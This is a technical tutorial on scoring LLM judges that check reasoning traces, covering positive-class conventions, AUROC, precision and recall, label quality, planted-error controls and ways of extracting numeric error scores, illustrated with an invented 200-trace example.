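# Scoring an LLM judge as a detector of incorrect reasoning: AUROC, precision and recall at a chosen threshold

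## What is measured when incorrect traces are the positive class

An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses text written by another model or by itself. That text is often a reasoning trace, the series of steps a current model usually writes before its final answer to a mathematics or programming question. The judge reads the question and the trace and decides whether the trace is correct. Developers use these decisions to withhold doubtful answers, to choose which answers a person should check, and to reward or penalise a model during training.

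In all of these uses, incorrect traces cause the harm. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) describes a deployer who sends low-scoring answers to a human reviewer, or reruns them with more computation, and releases the rest. A wrong answer that the judge rates highly therefore reaches the user without review or a rerun. The judge's purpose is to detect errors. Statisticians call the class that a detector looks for the positive class, even when it is undesirable, so incorrect traces are the positives and correct traces are the negatives. Swapping the two classes leaves accuracy unchanged but changes precision, recall and F1, and a good share of the confusion in published results comes from this choice.

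### From a score to a verdict

Every trace already has a label, correct or incorrect, assigned independently of the judge. The judge gives each trace an error score, with higher scores for traces it rates as more likely to be incorrect. Traces that score at or above a chosen threshold are flagged as incorrect, and the others pass. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, but its detector is a classifier trained on features of a model's internal computation, and it scores single reasoning steps instead of whole traces. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, usually to both incorrect and correct traces.

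In this invented example, a judge scores 200 traces, of which 40 are incorrect and 160 are correct. The prevalence, or share of traces that are incorrect, is therefore 0.20. The judge uses only six different error scores.

| Error score | Incorrect traces | Correct traces |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 10 | 12 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 40 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 160 |

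The scores help distinguish incorrect traces from correct ones. Eight of the nine traces scored 0.70 are incorrect, compared with two of the 82 scored 0.02. But both classes appear at every score, so no threshold separates them without missing some incorrect traces, flagging some correct ones, or both.

A threshold of 0.20 flags the top three rows of the table and passes the bottom three. Sorting the rows by verdict and true label gives the four cells of the confusion matrix.

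| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect traces | 28 caught (true positives, TP) | 12 missed (false negatives, FN) | 40 |
| Correct traces | 16 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 144 rightly passed (true negatives, TN) | 160 |
| Total | 44 | 156 | 200 |

In the terms "true positive", "false positive", "true negative" and "false negative", the second word is the judge's verdict, "positive" for a flag and "negative" for a pass. The first word indicates whether that verdict was right, so a false negative is an incorrect trace that the judge passed.

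A trace is flagged when its score is at or above the threshold, and 22 traces score exactly 0.20, the threshold used here. If the code uses "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to", none of those 22 are flagged, and the judge catches 18 incorrect traces instead of 28. Ties on the threshold are common because LLM judges often use only a few distinct scores.

### The formulas

All the basic measures at a threshold are ratios of these four counts.

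| Measure | Formula | Value at threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 28 / 40 = 0.70 |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 16 / 160 = 0.10 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 28 / 44 = 0.64 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN) | 172 / 200 = 0.86 |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 56 / 84 = 0.67 |

Recall, also called the true positive rate or sensitivity, is the share of incorrect traces that the judge flags. The false-alarm rate, also called the false positive rate or one minus specificity, is the share of correct traces that the judge flags. Each is calculated within a single true class, which is one row of the confusion matrix. Precision is the share of the 44 flagged traces that are incorrect, so it is calculated within a column.

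People often confuse the false-alarm rate with the complement of precision. Both have the number of false alarms, here 16, as the numerator. Dividing by the 160 correct traces gives a false-alarm rate of 0.10, while dividing by the 44 flagged traces gives 36%, the share of flagged traces that a reviewer will find to be correct.

Of the 156 traces that passed, 12 are incorrect, a share of 0.08, which Gulati and Wunder call the residual risk. It is the error rate that users encounter if nobody checks the traces that passed. It can be low even when recall is poor, because most traces were correct to begin with. Releasing all 200 traces unchecked would give an error rate of only 0.20.

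F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In counts, it equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which here is 56 / 84. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two values. If the judge flagged every trace, recall would be 1 and precision 0.20, so their ordinary mean would be 0.60 but F1 would be 0.33.

Accuracy is the easiest of the five to explain and the worst guide to error detection. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which compares small language models as judges, uses the usual definition, the share of verdicts that agree with the true label. This definition counts missed errors and false alarms equally, and the larger class contributes most of the score. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) describes two classifiers that both have precision and recall of 0.50, but one has an accuracy of 0.67 and the other 0.90. The accuracies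 differ only because of the share of positives, which the figures imply is one in three for the first classifier and one in ten for the second.

Something similar happens in the invented set when the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Accuracy increases from 0.86 to 0.87, but recall falls from 0.70 to 0.45. At 0.40, the judge flags 18 incorrect traces and 4 correct ones. Someone choosing between these two thresholds by accuracy would pick 0.40, which misses more than half of the incorrect traces.

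### Why the choice of positive class matters

A judge that calls every trace correct detects no errors, yet its accuracy on the 200 traces is 160 / 200, or 0.80. With correct traces as the positive class, its recall is 1, its precision is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.89. If incorrect traces are the positive class instead, its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined (0 / 0) because it flags no traces. Its F1, calculated from counts, is 0 / 40, or 0.

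| | Judge that calls everything correct | Example judge at threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| F1, correct traces positive | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| F1, incorrect traces positive | 0 | 0.67 |

All values in the right-hand column come from the same set of verdicts. When correct traces are the positive class, the 144 correct traces that the judge passed are true positives, the 12 missed errors are false positives and the 16 false alarms are false negatives, so F1 is 288 / 316, or 0.91. On this measure, a judge that catches 28 of 40 errors scores 0.02 higher than one that catches none, and only the bottom row shows a useful difference between them.

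F1 behaves this way because it ignores true negatives. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) points out this omission, and also that F1 focuses on a single class and changes when the class labels are swapped. When incorrect traces are the positive class, F1 leaves out the 144 correct traces that the judge passed. Swapping the labels turns these traces into true positives, which then dominate the formula.

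*Extending F1 metric, probabilistic approach* (2022) gives an extreme example of this effect. Of 10,000 samples, 9,950 belong to one class and 50 to the other, and the classifier labels 8,955 and 45 of them correctly. F1 is 0.95 when the large class is positive but 0.08 when the small class is, because the 995 false alarms far outnumber the 45 detections. F1 was the only one of the five measures compared in the paper that changed when the classes were swapped.

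Real reasoning datasets can be as imbalanced as that. In the data that Zhao and colleagues assembled, incorrect steps make up 6.6% of the steps in solutions to GSM8K (a benchmark of school-level word problems), 1.2% of those in synthetic arithmetic problems, and 0.2% of those in synthetic Boolean problems. A detector that labeled every Boolean step correct would have an accuracy of 99.8%. Zhao and colleagues treat the incorrect label as positive for every measure because they aim to detect reasoning failures. Some other papers on judging reasoning treat correct traces as the positive class.

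The judge that calls everything correct is also more realistic than it sounds. In *ReasonOps* (2026), models read their own traces and predicted whether the answer was right. They predicted "correct" at similar rates for correct and incorrect traces.

AUROC measures how well the scores rank the traces. It stays the same when incorrect traces replace correct ones as the positive class, provided that the score is also reversed. This is because the chance that a random incorrect trace has a higher error score than a random correct trace equals the chance that the correct trace has the higher correctness score. Reversing only the labels or only the score turns an AUROC of 0.80 into 0.20, so a result well below 0.50 is often due to a coding mistake.

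### The same cells under other names

Zhao and colleagues code an incorrect step as 1 and a correct step as 0, and their score rises with the likelihood of an error, so their true positive rate is recall as defined above. Gulati and Wunder code an error as 0, and their score rises with confidence in correctness, so they select the lowest-scoring answers for review. They are still detecting errors, and they write "error recall" and "error prevalence" in full to avoid confusion. Where their judge gives a probability of correctness, one minus that probability serves as an error score.

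In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) give an LLM judge a checklist of known error patterns. They define "specificity" as the share of incorrect traces that the judge classifies as incorrect, so correct traces are their positive class and "recall" is the share of correct traces that pass. Their introduction uses "error recall" for what the experiments call specificity. *trajectory-judge* (2026), which evaluates judges on runs of AI agents, takes faulty runs as the positive class, so its specificity is the share of clean runs that the judge classifies as clean. At threshold 0.20, the invented judge has a specificity of 0.70 by the first definition and 0.90 by the second.

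*SLMJury* uses "false positive" for a wrong solution that the judge accepts and "false negative" for a correct solution that it rejects. The paper reports that most errors made by its best judges are false positives, so these judges are too lenient. A reader who assumes that incorrect solutions are the positive class would conclude that they are too harsh.

| What happened | Zhao and colleagues | Weir and colleagues | Laddha and colleagues |
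|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect, flagged | True positive | True negative | Correct verdict |
| Incorrect, passed | False negative | False positive | False positive |
| Correct, flagged | False positive | False negative | False negative |
| Correct, passed | True negative | True positive | Correct verdict |
| Share of incorrect flagged | True positive rate, recall | Specificity | No separate name |
| Share of correct flagged | False positive rate | One minus recall | No separate name |

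Precision and recall computed with correct answers as the positive class sometimes don't show how many incorrect answers a judge caught. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) reports a precision of 98.89% and a recall of 100% for its LLM judge, with answers "consistent" with the reference as the positives. A judge that rightly accepted 89 answers and wrongly accepted one would get these figures, for example. It would have caught none of the inconsistent answers if the set contained only one, but nine if the set contained ten. The counts of true and false positives and negatives would show how many it caught.

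When incorrect traces are the positive class, AUROC is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen incorrect trace a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as one half. Precision is the fraction of traces flagged at the chosen threshold that are incorrect. Recall is the fraction of all incorrect traces that the judge flags at that threshold.

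## Labelling the traces and building the test set

Recall, precision and AUROC all compare the judge's output with labels from another source. If some labels are wrong, or were made for a different question from the one in the judge's prompt, a correct judgement can lower the judge's scores. The first step is therefore to define "incorrect".

### Three meanings of "incorrect"

A trace can be incorrect because its final answer is wrong, because at least one of its steps is invalid, or because it omits a necessary step. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, surveyed the criteria researchers use and found little agreement on terms. They call a step valid if it contains no error, and coherent if the earlier steps supply what it relies on. Deleting a step from a sound trace makes the next step incoherent but leaves it valid, because a reader could still work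 it out. Coherence is more subjective than validity. For example, two teams that annotated the same collection of science explanations disagreed on whether "A part of something is present in that something" is a necessary step.

A trace that reaches the right answer by unsound steps gets a "correct" label if only the final answer is graded, but an "incorrect" label if the steps are checked. For example, crossing out the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same method fails for most fractions.

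The example comes from *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025). Four annotators with university training in mathematics checked 680 solutions, four for each of 170 problems. The solutions came from a small model whose training had rewarded only correct final answers. The annotators found 131 cases of a correct answer with unsound reasoning and sorted them into six categories. The most common, with 34 cases, was an operation whose conditions the model never checked, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. The "miracle steps" of the title accounted for 21 cases, in which the model wrote down the correct result after disconnected or invalid steps. The model may have recalled many of these answers from memory. When the researchers made it answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the miracle-step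 cases, compared with 63% of the other unsound solutions.

The researchers also compared an LLM judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, with human annotators on 859 solutions. They call a solution a "true positive" if its reasoning is sound and a "false positive" if it is not, which implies that all 859 reached the right answer.

| | Gemini: unsound | Gemini: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans: unsound | 295 | 9 | 304 |
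| Humans: sound | 93 | 462 | 555 |
| Total | 388 | 471 | 859 |

With the human labels, and unsound solutions as the positive class, Gemini's recall is 295 / 304, or 0.97, and its precision is 295 / 388, or 0.76. With final-answer labels, the set contains no incorrect traces, so all 388 flags count as false alarms, including the 295 that the annotators confirmed. The paper's F1 of 0.90 matches these counts only if sound solutions are the positive class; for unsound solutions, F1 is 0.85.

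A milder version of this can happen in the invented set. Suppose its 40 incorrect traces are those with a wrong final answer, and each also contains an invalid step. Suppose also that 10 of the 160 right answers rest on unsound steps, and that the judge flags 6 of those 10 at threshold 0.20.

| | Final-answer labels | Step-validity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect traces | 40 | 50 |
| Recall | 28 / 40 = 0.70 | 34 / 50 = 0.68 |
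| False-alarm rate | 16 / 160 = 0.10 | 10 / 150 = 0.07 |
| Precision | 28 / 44 = 0.64 | 34 / 44 = 0.77 |

The judge's verdicts are the same in both columns.

On hard problems, the two kinds of label can disagree far more often than this. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding errors in mathematical solutions, reports that the share of right-answer solutions containing an erroneous step ranges from 3.5% in one of its four subsets to 32.2% in OlympiadBench and 51.8% in Omni-MATH, both made up of competition problems.

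The right definition of incorrect reasoning depends on how the traces will be used. A deployer who shows users only the final answer can reasonably use final-answer labels, but a developer who trains a model on the traces or shows users the working needs step labels. The judge's prompt should use the same definition as the labels. For example, the prompt for checking steps in *trajectory-judge* states that a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure.

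Labellers also need a rule for mistakes that a model makes and then corrects, which are common in long traces. In *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators looked for the first "significant error", a step that contains incorrect reasoning or that the model would have to revise to reach the correct solution. By this rule, a trace with a corrected mistake is still incorrect, although a labeller who only checked whether the final argument holds would label it correct. The rule also labels every step after the first error as incorrect, so the share of incorrect steps depends on how early the first error occurs in each trace.

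### What each source of labels gets wrong

Matching the final answer against a key is easy, but it makes mistakes even in judging the answer. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, found that their grader had rejected correct answers that used "true" or "false" where the key had "yes" or "no", and answers to true-or-false questions where the key gave a letter. Correcting these labels changed their detector's AUROC by only 0.004 at most.

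Grading errors can have a larger effect on measured recall when correct traces far outnumber incorrect ones. If a grader wrongly rejected 8 of the 160 correct traces in the invented set, an error rate of 5%, the set would appear to contain 48 incorrect traces. A perfect judge would flag only the 40 that are really incorrect, so its measured recall would be 0.83.

Human step labels can identify unsound reasoning behind a right answer, but they depend on the instructions and on which solutions labellers see. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) introduced PRM800K, which contains 800,000 labels for the steps of 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers could mark an ambiguous step "neutral", and the prevalence of incorrect traces depends on whether users of the data later count such steps as positive or negative. The researchers also tried to avoid showing labellers solutions with obvious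 errors, so the incorrect solutions in the data are probably harder to detect than those in a random sample, and a judge's recall on them may be lower than in ordinary use.

Labelling instructions differ most on steps that are true but unjustified. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels that mark the first unjustified step. At three successive points in training, 158, 236 and then 379 of the verifier's flags came earlier than the ProcessBench labels. The researchers think the difference in convention explains most of these early flags, but have not tested this.

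LeanPRM translates each step into the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and gets its labels from Lean. This removes human disagreement but adds translation errors. In one of the paper's examples, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The translation refers to the library result in a form that the installed version of the library does not accept, so the step gets the label "incorrect".

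Some datasets take their labels from a language model. *PRO-Step* (2026), which studies models that search for documents while they reason, compared such labels with those of a frontier model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the step added useful information. Reasoning steps made up only 10% of this audit, but they make up nearly all the steps in a set of mathematical traces.

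Planting errors avoids the labelling problem, because whoever alters a trace knows where the error is. For *C²-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 PRM800K solutions in which people had labelled every step correct and useful. A language model rewrote one step in the middle of each solution so that it sounded plausible but contradicted earlier steps. Everything else stayed the same, including the final answer, so answer matching would label all 450 altered traces correct.

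Three LLM judges assessed the altered solutions and, as a control, the originals. In one test, they received the solution up to the step in question and assessed only that step. In the other, they received the whole solution and identified the first bad step, if any.

| Judge | Single step: altered flagged | Single step: original flagged | Whole trace: altered flagged | Whole trace: original flagged |
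|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

On whole traces, the judges had a recall of about 90%, but they also flagged 40% to 55% of the originals. Mittal and Arike count all of those flags as false alarms. Some could be real gaps that the PRM800K labellers overlooked, and only having people recheck the flagged originals would show how many.

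Planted errors also have weaknesses. The label is right only if the rewritten step is inconsistent. Mittal and Arike report that all three judges caught 79.8% of the alterations, which is evidence that the rewritten steps usually are inconsistent but also suggests that most are easy to spot. In addition, the later steps continue as if the original step were still there, whereas a model that makes a real mistake usually builds on it.

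Mittal and Arike tested missing steps by deleting 10% to 70% of the middle steps and having the judges score completeness from 0 to 4. Mean scores stayed around 3 even at 70%. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which was given the deleted steps. GPT-4.1 was also one of the judges under test, so comparing the judges' scores with the reference scores measures agreement with a judge that had more information, more than correctness.

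### Why planted errors need paired controls

*trajectory-judge* shows how misleading recall on planted errors can be without a control. Its 400 runs simulate a customer-support agent that handles refund requests by looking up orders, checking policies and issuing refunds. A fixed script produced 100 clean runs that follow the procedure exactly. The other 300 each contain one planted fault, with 50 runs for each of six fault types. Four of these types leave the agent's reply to the customer the same as in the clean run.

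Two judges used the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. One saw only the customer's request and the reply, while the other saw every step and was told to check each one. Each judge's score, called "paired discrimination", is the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags.

| Planted fault | Reply | Reply-only judge: recall | Reply-only judge: paired | Step-checking judge: recall | Step-checking judge: paired |
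|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | Unchanged | 0.34 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Requests the policy for an invented product | Unchanged | 0.34 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refunds without checking eligibility | Unchanged | 0.74 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | Unchanged | 0.76 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stops before finishing | Changed | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
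| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Changed | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Four fault types leave the reply unchanged, so the reply-only judge gets the same input as for the clean run and cannot detect the fault. Its recall of 34% to 76% on these types is just the rate at which it flags the clean originals. That rate depends on the kind of request. The judge flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, but none of 50 in which the agent rightly passed the case to a person because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. The two fault types with the highest recall occur only in refund cases, where the judge often flagged clean runs too. When the author repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four types fell to between 20% and 26%, and paired discrimination was still zero.

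The step-checking judge flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs. It did much worse on invented promises, which used four different sentences. It caught the voucher sentence all 8 times, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. The recall of 0.18 for the whole type therefore mostly reflects how often the voucher sentence appeared.

The judge's instructions mattered as well as its access to the steps. When the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, its paired discrimination on faults that leave the reply unchanged was 0.69 instead of 1.00.

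These are agent runs in one simulated support desk, not mathematical proofs, and the rates will not carry over to reasoning traces. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones. The same 14B model acted as the agent in 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 of them faulty, all because they stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these 13, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session. The 7 it missed ended with a reply that read as if the issue had been resolved, and none of the planted faults did.

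Any altered trace, including a mathematical one, can be paired with its original. The judge assesses both, and the evaluator reports both flag rates. A trace with a natural error has no clean original, so the nearest substitute is a correct trace for the same problem, which at least keeps the problem's difficulty constant.

### Traces to leave out

Some traces stop at the token limit before reaching an answer, and others give an answer that the grader cannot parse. Answer matching usually labels both incorrect, although every step may be valid. Subhnil and colleagues sampled 144,000 traces from each of two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. About 20% of the 4B model's traces and 17% of the 8B model's were labelled incorrect. At least 2,853 of the 4B model's incorrect traces and 2,994 of the 8B model's were labelled that way only because the grader could not parse the answer. Excluding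 those traces would lower the prevalence of incorrect traces to about 18% and 16%.

Leaving traces out can change recall too. Suppose 10 of the 40 incorrect traces in the invented set are truncated, and the judge flags all 10 because they have no answer. Leaving them out lowers prevalence from 0.20 to 0.16 (30/190), recall from 0.70 to 0.60 (18/30), and precision from 0.64 to 0.53 (18/34). The false-alarm rate stays at 0.10. A simple program can detect a missing answer, so the lower recall is a better measure of what the judge adds.

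Excluding whole categories of problem is riskier. Subhnil and colleagues removed every problem with a yes-or-no or single-letter answer to get rid of the grading errors, and lost 47% of the 4B model's incorrect traces. The annotators of the miracle steps discarded four problems they could not assess with confidence, which is sensible but probably makes a test set easier. An evaluator should count exclusions separately for correct and incorrect traces wherever labels are available, and give the reason for each group of exclusions.

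When a judge returns no readable verdict, the trace still has a valid label. Dropping such traces would favour a judge that fails to give readable verdicts on the hard ones. *trajectory-judge* counts an unreadable verdict as a pass with a confidence of 0.5, though all 2,000 of its verdicts were readable.

### How many incorrect traces

The uncertainty in a recall estimate depends on the number of incorrect traces, not the size of the whole test set. If recall is r on n independent incorrect traces, an approximate 95% confidence interval is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / n).

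| Incorrect traces | Interval for a recall of 0.70 | Total traces at prevalence 0.20 | Total traces at prevalence 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.56 to 0.84 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.79 | 500 | 5,000 |
| 320 | 0.65 to 0.75 | 1,600 | 16,000 |

With only 40 incorrect traces, the invented set could not distinguish a judge with a recall of 0.60 from one with a recall of 0.80. Estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a few hundred incorrect traces, and an evaluator who wants to report recall for each type of error needs enough traces of each type. With 50 faults per type, the recall of 0.34 in *trajectory-judge* has an interval from 0.22 to 0.48.

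Correct traces matter in the same way for estimating the false-alarm rate. The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of runs were faulty, its precision would be 0.55 rather than 1.00.

If errors are rare, an evaluator can add incorrect traces to the test set. Recall and the false-alarm rate remain valid as long as the added traces resemble the natural ones, but the evaluator needs to correct precision for the artificially high share of incorrect traces.

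The formula treats traces as independent, but traces for the same problem are not. The usual remedy is a bootstrap, which randomly resamples whole problems instead of single traces many times and recalculates the result each time.

### Splitting by problem

An evaluator needs to adjust the prompt and choose the threshold on one part of the data and compute the reported result on another, since tuning and testing on the same traces overstates the judge's performance. All traces for a given problem should go into the same part. Otherwise the tuning set contains other attempts at the test problems, and anything learned about a particular problem, such as its answer or difficulty, carries over to the test.

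Subhnil and colleagues measured this leakage using a probe, a small network that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the final answer will be right. They trained it on about four traces for each of 35,854 problems, once with a split by problem and once with a split by trace. In the split by trace, 97.6% of the validation traces shared a problem with at least one training trace.

| | Split by problem | Split by trace |
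|---|---|---|
| AUROC, 4B model | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| AUROC, 8B model | 0.809 | 0.817 |
| Difference in miss rate between two kinds of failure, 4B model | 0.037 | 0.085 |
| Difference in miss rate between two kinds of failure, 8B model | 0.125 | 0.119 |

AUROC barely changed, but AUROC alone does not show how much the split matters. The lower rows compare traces that one step made unrecoverable with traces where another attempt would probably have succeeded, after adjusting for difficulty, length and other variables. For the 4B model, the difference more than doubled under the split by trace. The researchers had decided in advance to count a difference as an effect only if it exceeded 0.08, so the leaky split would have moved the result from below that threshold to above it.

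Leakage is probably smaller for an off-the-shelf judge with a fixed prompt than for a probe with 15 million parameters, because a single threshold can store far less about a problem. It grows if the evaluator trains the judge or puts worked examples from the tuning set into its prompt. An altered trace and its original should also stay in the same split, because they differ in only one step.

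## Getting an error score from the judge

A judge that returns only a verdict gives one recall and one false-alarm rate. To calculate AUROC or choose a threshold, an evaluator needs a numeric score for every trace. The five common ways to get one require anywhere from a single output token to many calls per trace.

### Five kinds of score

The cheapest score is the probability the judge gives each verdict at the point where it has to write one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Gulati and Wunder ask the judge whether the answer is correct, add up the probabilities of the tokens that mean YES and of those that mean NO, and normalise:

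p(YES) = P(YES tokens) / (P(YES tokens) + P(NO tokens))

The error score is 1 − p(YES). If the YES tokens have a total probability of 0.63 and the NO tokens 0.27, with the other 0.10 spread over unrelated words, p(YES) is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.27) = 0.70 and the error score is 0.30.

This takes one call and one output token, but the provider has to return log-probabilities, and many don't. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that as of March 2026, Anthropic's Claude models returned none, and OpenAI's reasoning models returned them only with reasoning turned off. Some services return only the 20 most likely tokens. If no form of NO is among them, the formula gives exactly 1, so all such traces tie at an error score of 0.

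It is also easy to read the wrong token. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to make a judge answer with one of four letters. The letter was not always the first token. The likeliest alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and word fragments, while the other three letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30, meaning probabilities of less than one in ten billion.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can prompt the judge to output a confidence from 0 to 100 with its verdict. This adds only a few tokens and works with any model. If c is the confidence divided by 100, the error score is c when the verdict is "incorrect" and 1 − c when it is "correct".

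A judge's stated confidence is usually too high. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 14 models pick the right answer from each of 350 pairs. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 39 percentage points. The best model, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time with a gap of 12 points. Overconfidence does not necessarily lower AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the traces. If a judge wrote 90 wherever 70 was justified and 95 wherever 80 was, the traces would stay in the same order.

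Another score is the share of repeated runs in which the judge returns "incorrect". The temperature must be above zero so that the output can vary between runs. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one and give noisy scores with only 11 possible values. Suppose the judge would call one trace incorrect in 40% of runs and another in 20%. With ten runs of each, the two traces tie about 12% of the time and come out in the wrong order about 10% of the time. More runs would reduce this noise but wouldn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. When Tian and colleagues used the share of ten runs that agreed with the majority as GPT-4o's confidence, the gap grew from 39 to 47 points.

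A judge can also rate the trace on a scale. The usual practice is to keep the likeliest rating and discard the other probabilities. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use all of them to calculate an expected rating:

expected rating = Σ p(v) × φ(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of rating token v, and φ(v) is the number it stands for. On a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct), probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for ratings of 2, 4 and 5 give an expected rating of 4.1. Rescaling this to the range 0 to 1 gives 0.775, so the error score is 1 − 0.775 = 0.225.

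Their own scale has 20 levels, and they average the scores over repeated runs and separate criteria. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Flash on pairs of agent runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, counting how often the successful run scored higher than the failed one. That share rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% with 16. Averaging three criteria gave 78.3%, compared with at most 76.4% for any one alone. Their standard setting of eight repeats and three criteria takes 24 calls per comparison, which is a lot of calls for a gain of a few percentage points. Their prompt also puts two runs side by side, so a run's score may depend on which other run it appears with. An evaluator who wants one threshold for all traces should show the judge one trace at a time.

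The VERDI method gets its score from what the judge writes before its verdict. The judge lists the claims in a text, checks each against a source document and gives a verdict, all in one call. A program then calculates seven features from this analysis:

- the share of the judge's intermediate conclusions that agree with its verdict;
- the share of claims on the majority side;
- the share of quoted evidence that really occurs in the source;
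- the numbers of words, hedges, negations and quotations.

A logistic regression fitted on labelled examples combines the features x₁ to x₇:

P(verdict is right) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₇x₇)))

VERDI needs no further calls, but it does need labelled verdicts to fit the weights b₀ to b₇, and the fitted weights may not work on other data. Weights fitted on checks of text about job applicants gave an AUROC of 0.52 on news summaries, which is close to chance. The method also misses wrong verdicts that the judge's reasoning consistently supports. For 59% of the wrong verdicts on FEVER, a benchmark of factual claims to check against Wikipedia, at least 80% of the intermediate conclusions agreed with the verdict.

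Qi and colleagues did not test VERDI on reasoning traces, and its agreement feature may work poorly on them. In the paper's worked example, the judge verifies two claims, finds a third fabricated and answers "no". The paper gives an agreement of 2/3, but by its own definition the value should be 1/3, because only the fabricated claim supports "no". By that definition, a judge that rejected a 20-step proof for one bad step would have an agreement of 1/20, so its correct verdict would look unreliable.

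### Confidence in a verdict is not an error score

VERDI's probability measures confidence in the judge's verdict, as does the token score that Tian and colleagues use, which is the larger of the two normalised probabilities. A trace with p(YES) = 0.95 and another with p(YES) = 0.05 both get a confidence of 0.95, although the judge rates the first as almost certainly correct and the second as almost certainly incorrect. Sorting traces by confidence therefore puts those rated most likely correct and those rated most likely incorrect together at the top. Such scores need to be converted to error scores in the same way as stated confidence.

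A stated confidence below 50 is ambiguous even after conversion. A verdict of "incorrect" with a confidence of 15 becomes an error score of 0.15, which makes the trace look sound, but the 15 may instead indicate a slight suspicion of an error. Asking the judge for the probability that the trace is incorrect avoids this ambiguity.

The two kinds of number also give two different AUROCs. The AUROC for error detection compares incorrect traces with correct ones. Many papers on judge confidence instead report how often a right verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one, which can be called the verdict AUROC. Both can be computed from the invented set if the judge's verdict is "incorrect" whenever the error score is at least 0.5.

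| Error score | Verdict | Confidence | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | Incorrect | 0.70 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.40 | Correct | 0.60 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.20 | Correct | 0.80 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.10 | Correct | 0.90 | 24 | 7 |
| 0.05 | Correct | 0.95 | 40 | 3 |
| 0.02 | Correct | 0.98 | 80 | 2 |
| Total | | | 167 | 33 |

AUROC is 0.884, from 40 × 160 pairs of traces. The verdict AUROC is 0.838, from 167 × 33 pairs of verdicts.

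The difference can be much larger. Suppose the judge flags the same 44 traces that were flagged at a threshold of 0.20, so that 172 verdicts are right and 28 are wrong, but reports a confidence of 0.95 or 0.99 in each verdict.

| Confidence | AUROC | Verdict AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 on right verdicts, 0.95 on wrong ones | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 0.95 on all verdicts | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 on right verdicts, 0.99 on wrong ones | 0.63 | 0.00 |

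In the bottom row, confidence is as misleading as possible, but the judge still ranks incorrect traces above correct ones more often than not because most of its verdicts are right. A low verdict AUROC therefore does not show that a judge is bad at finding incorrect traces.

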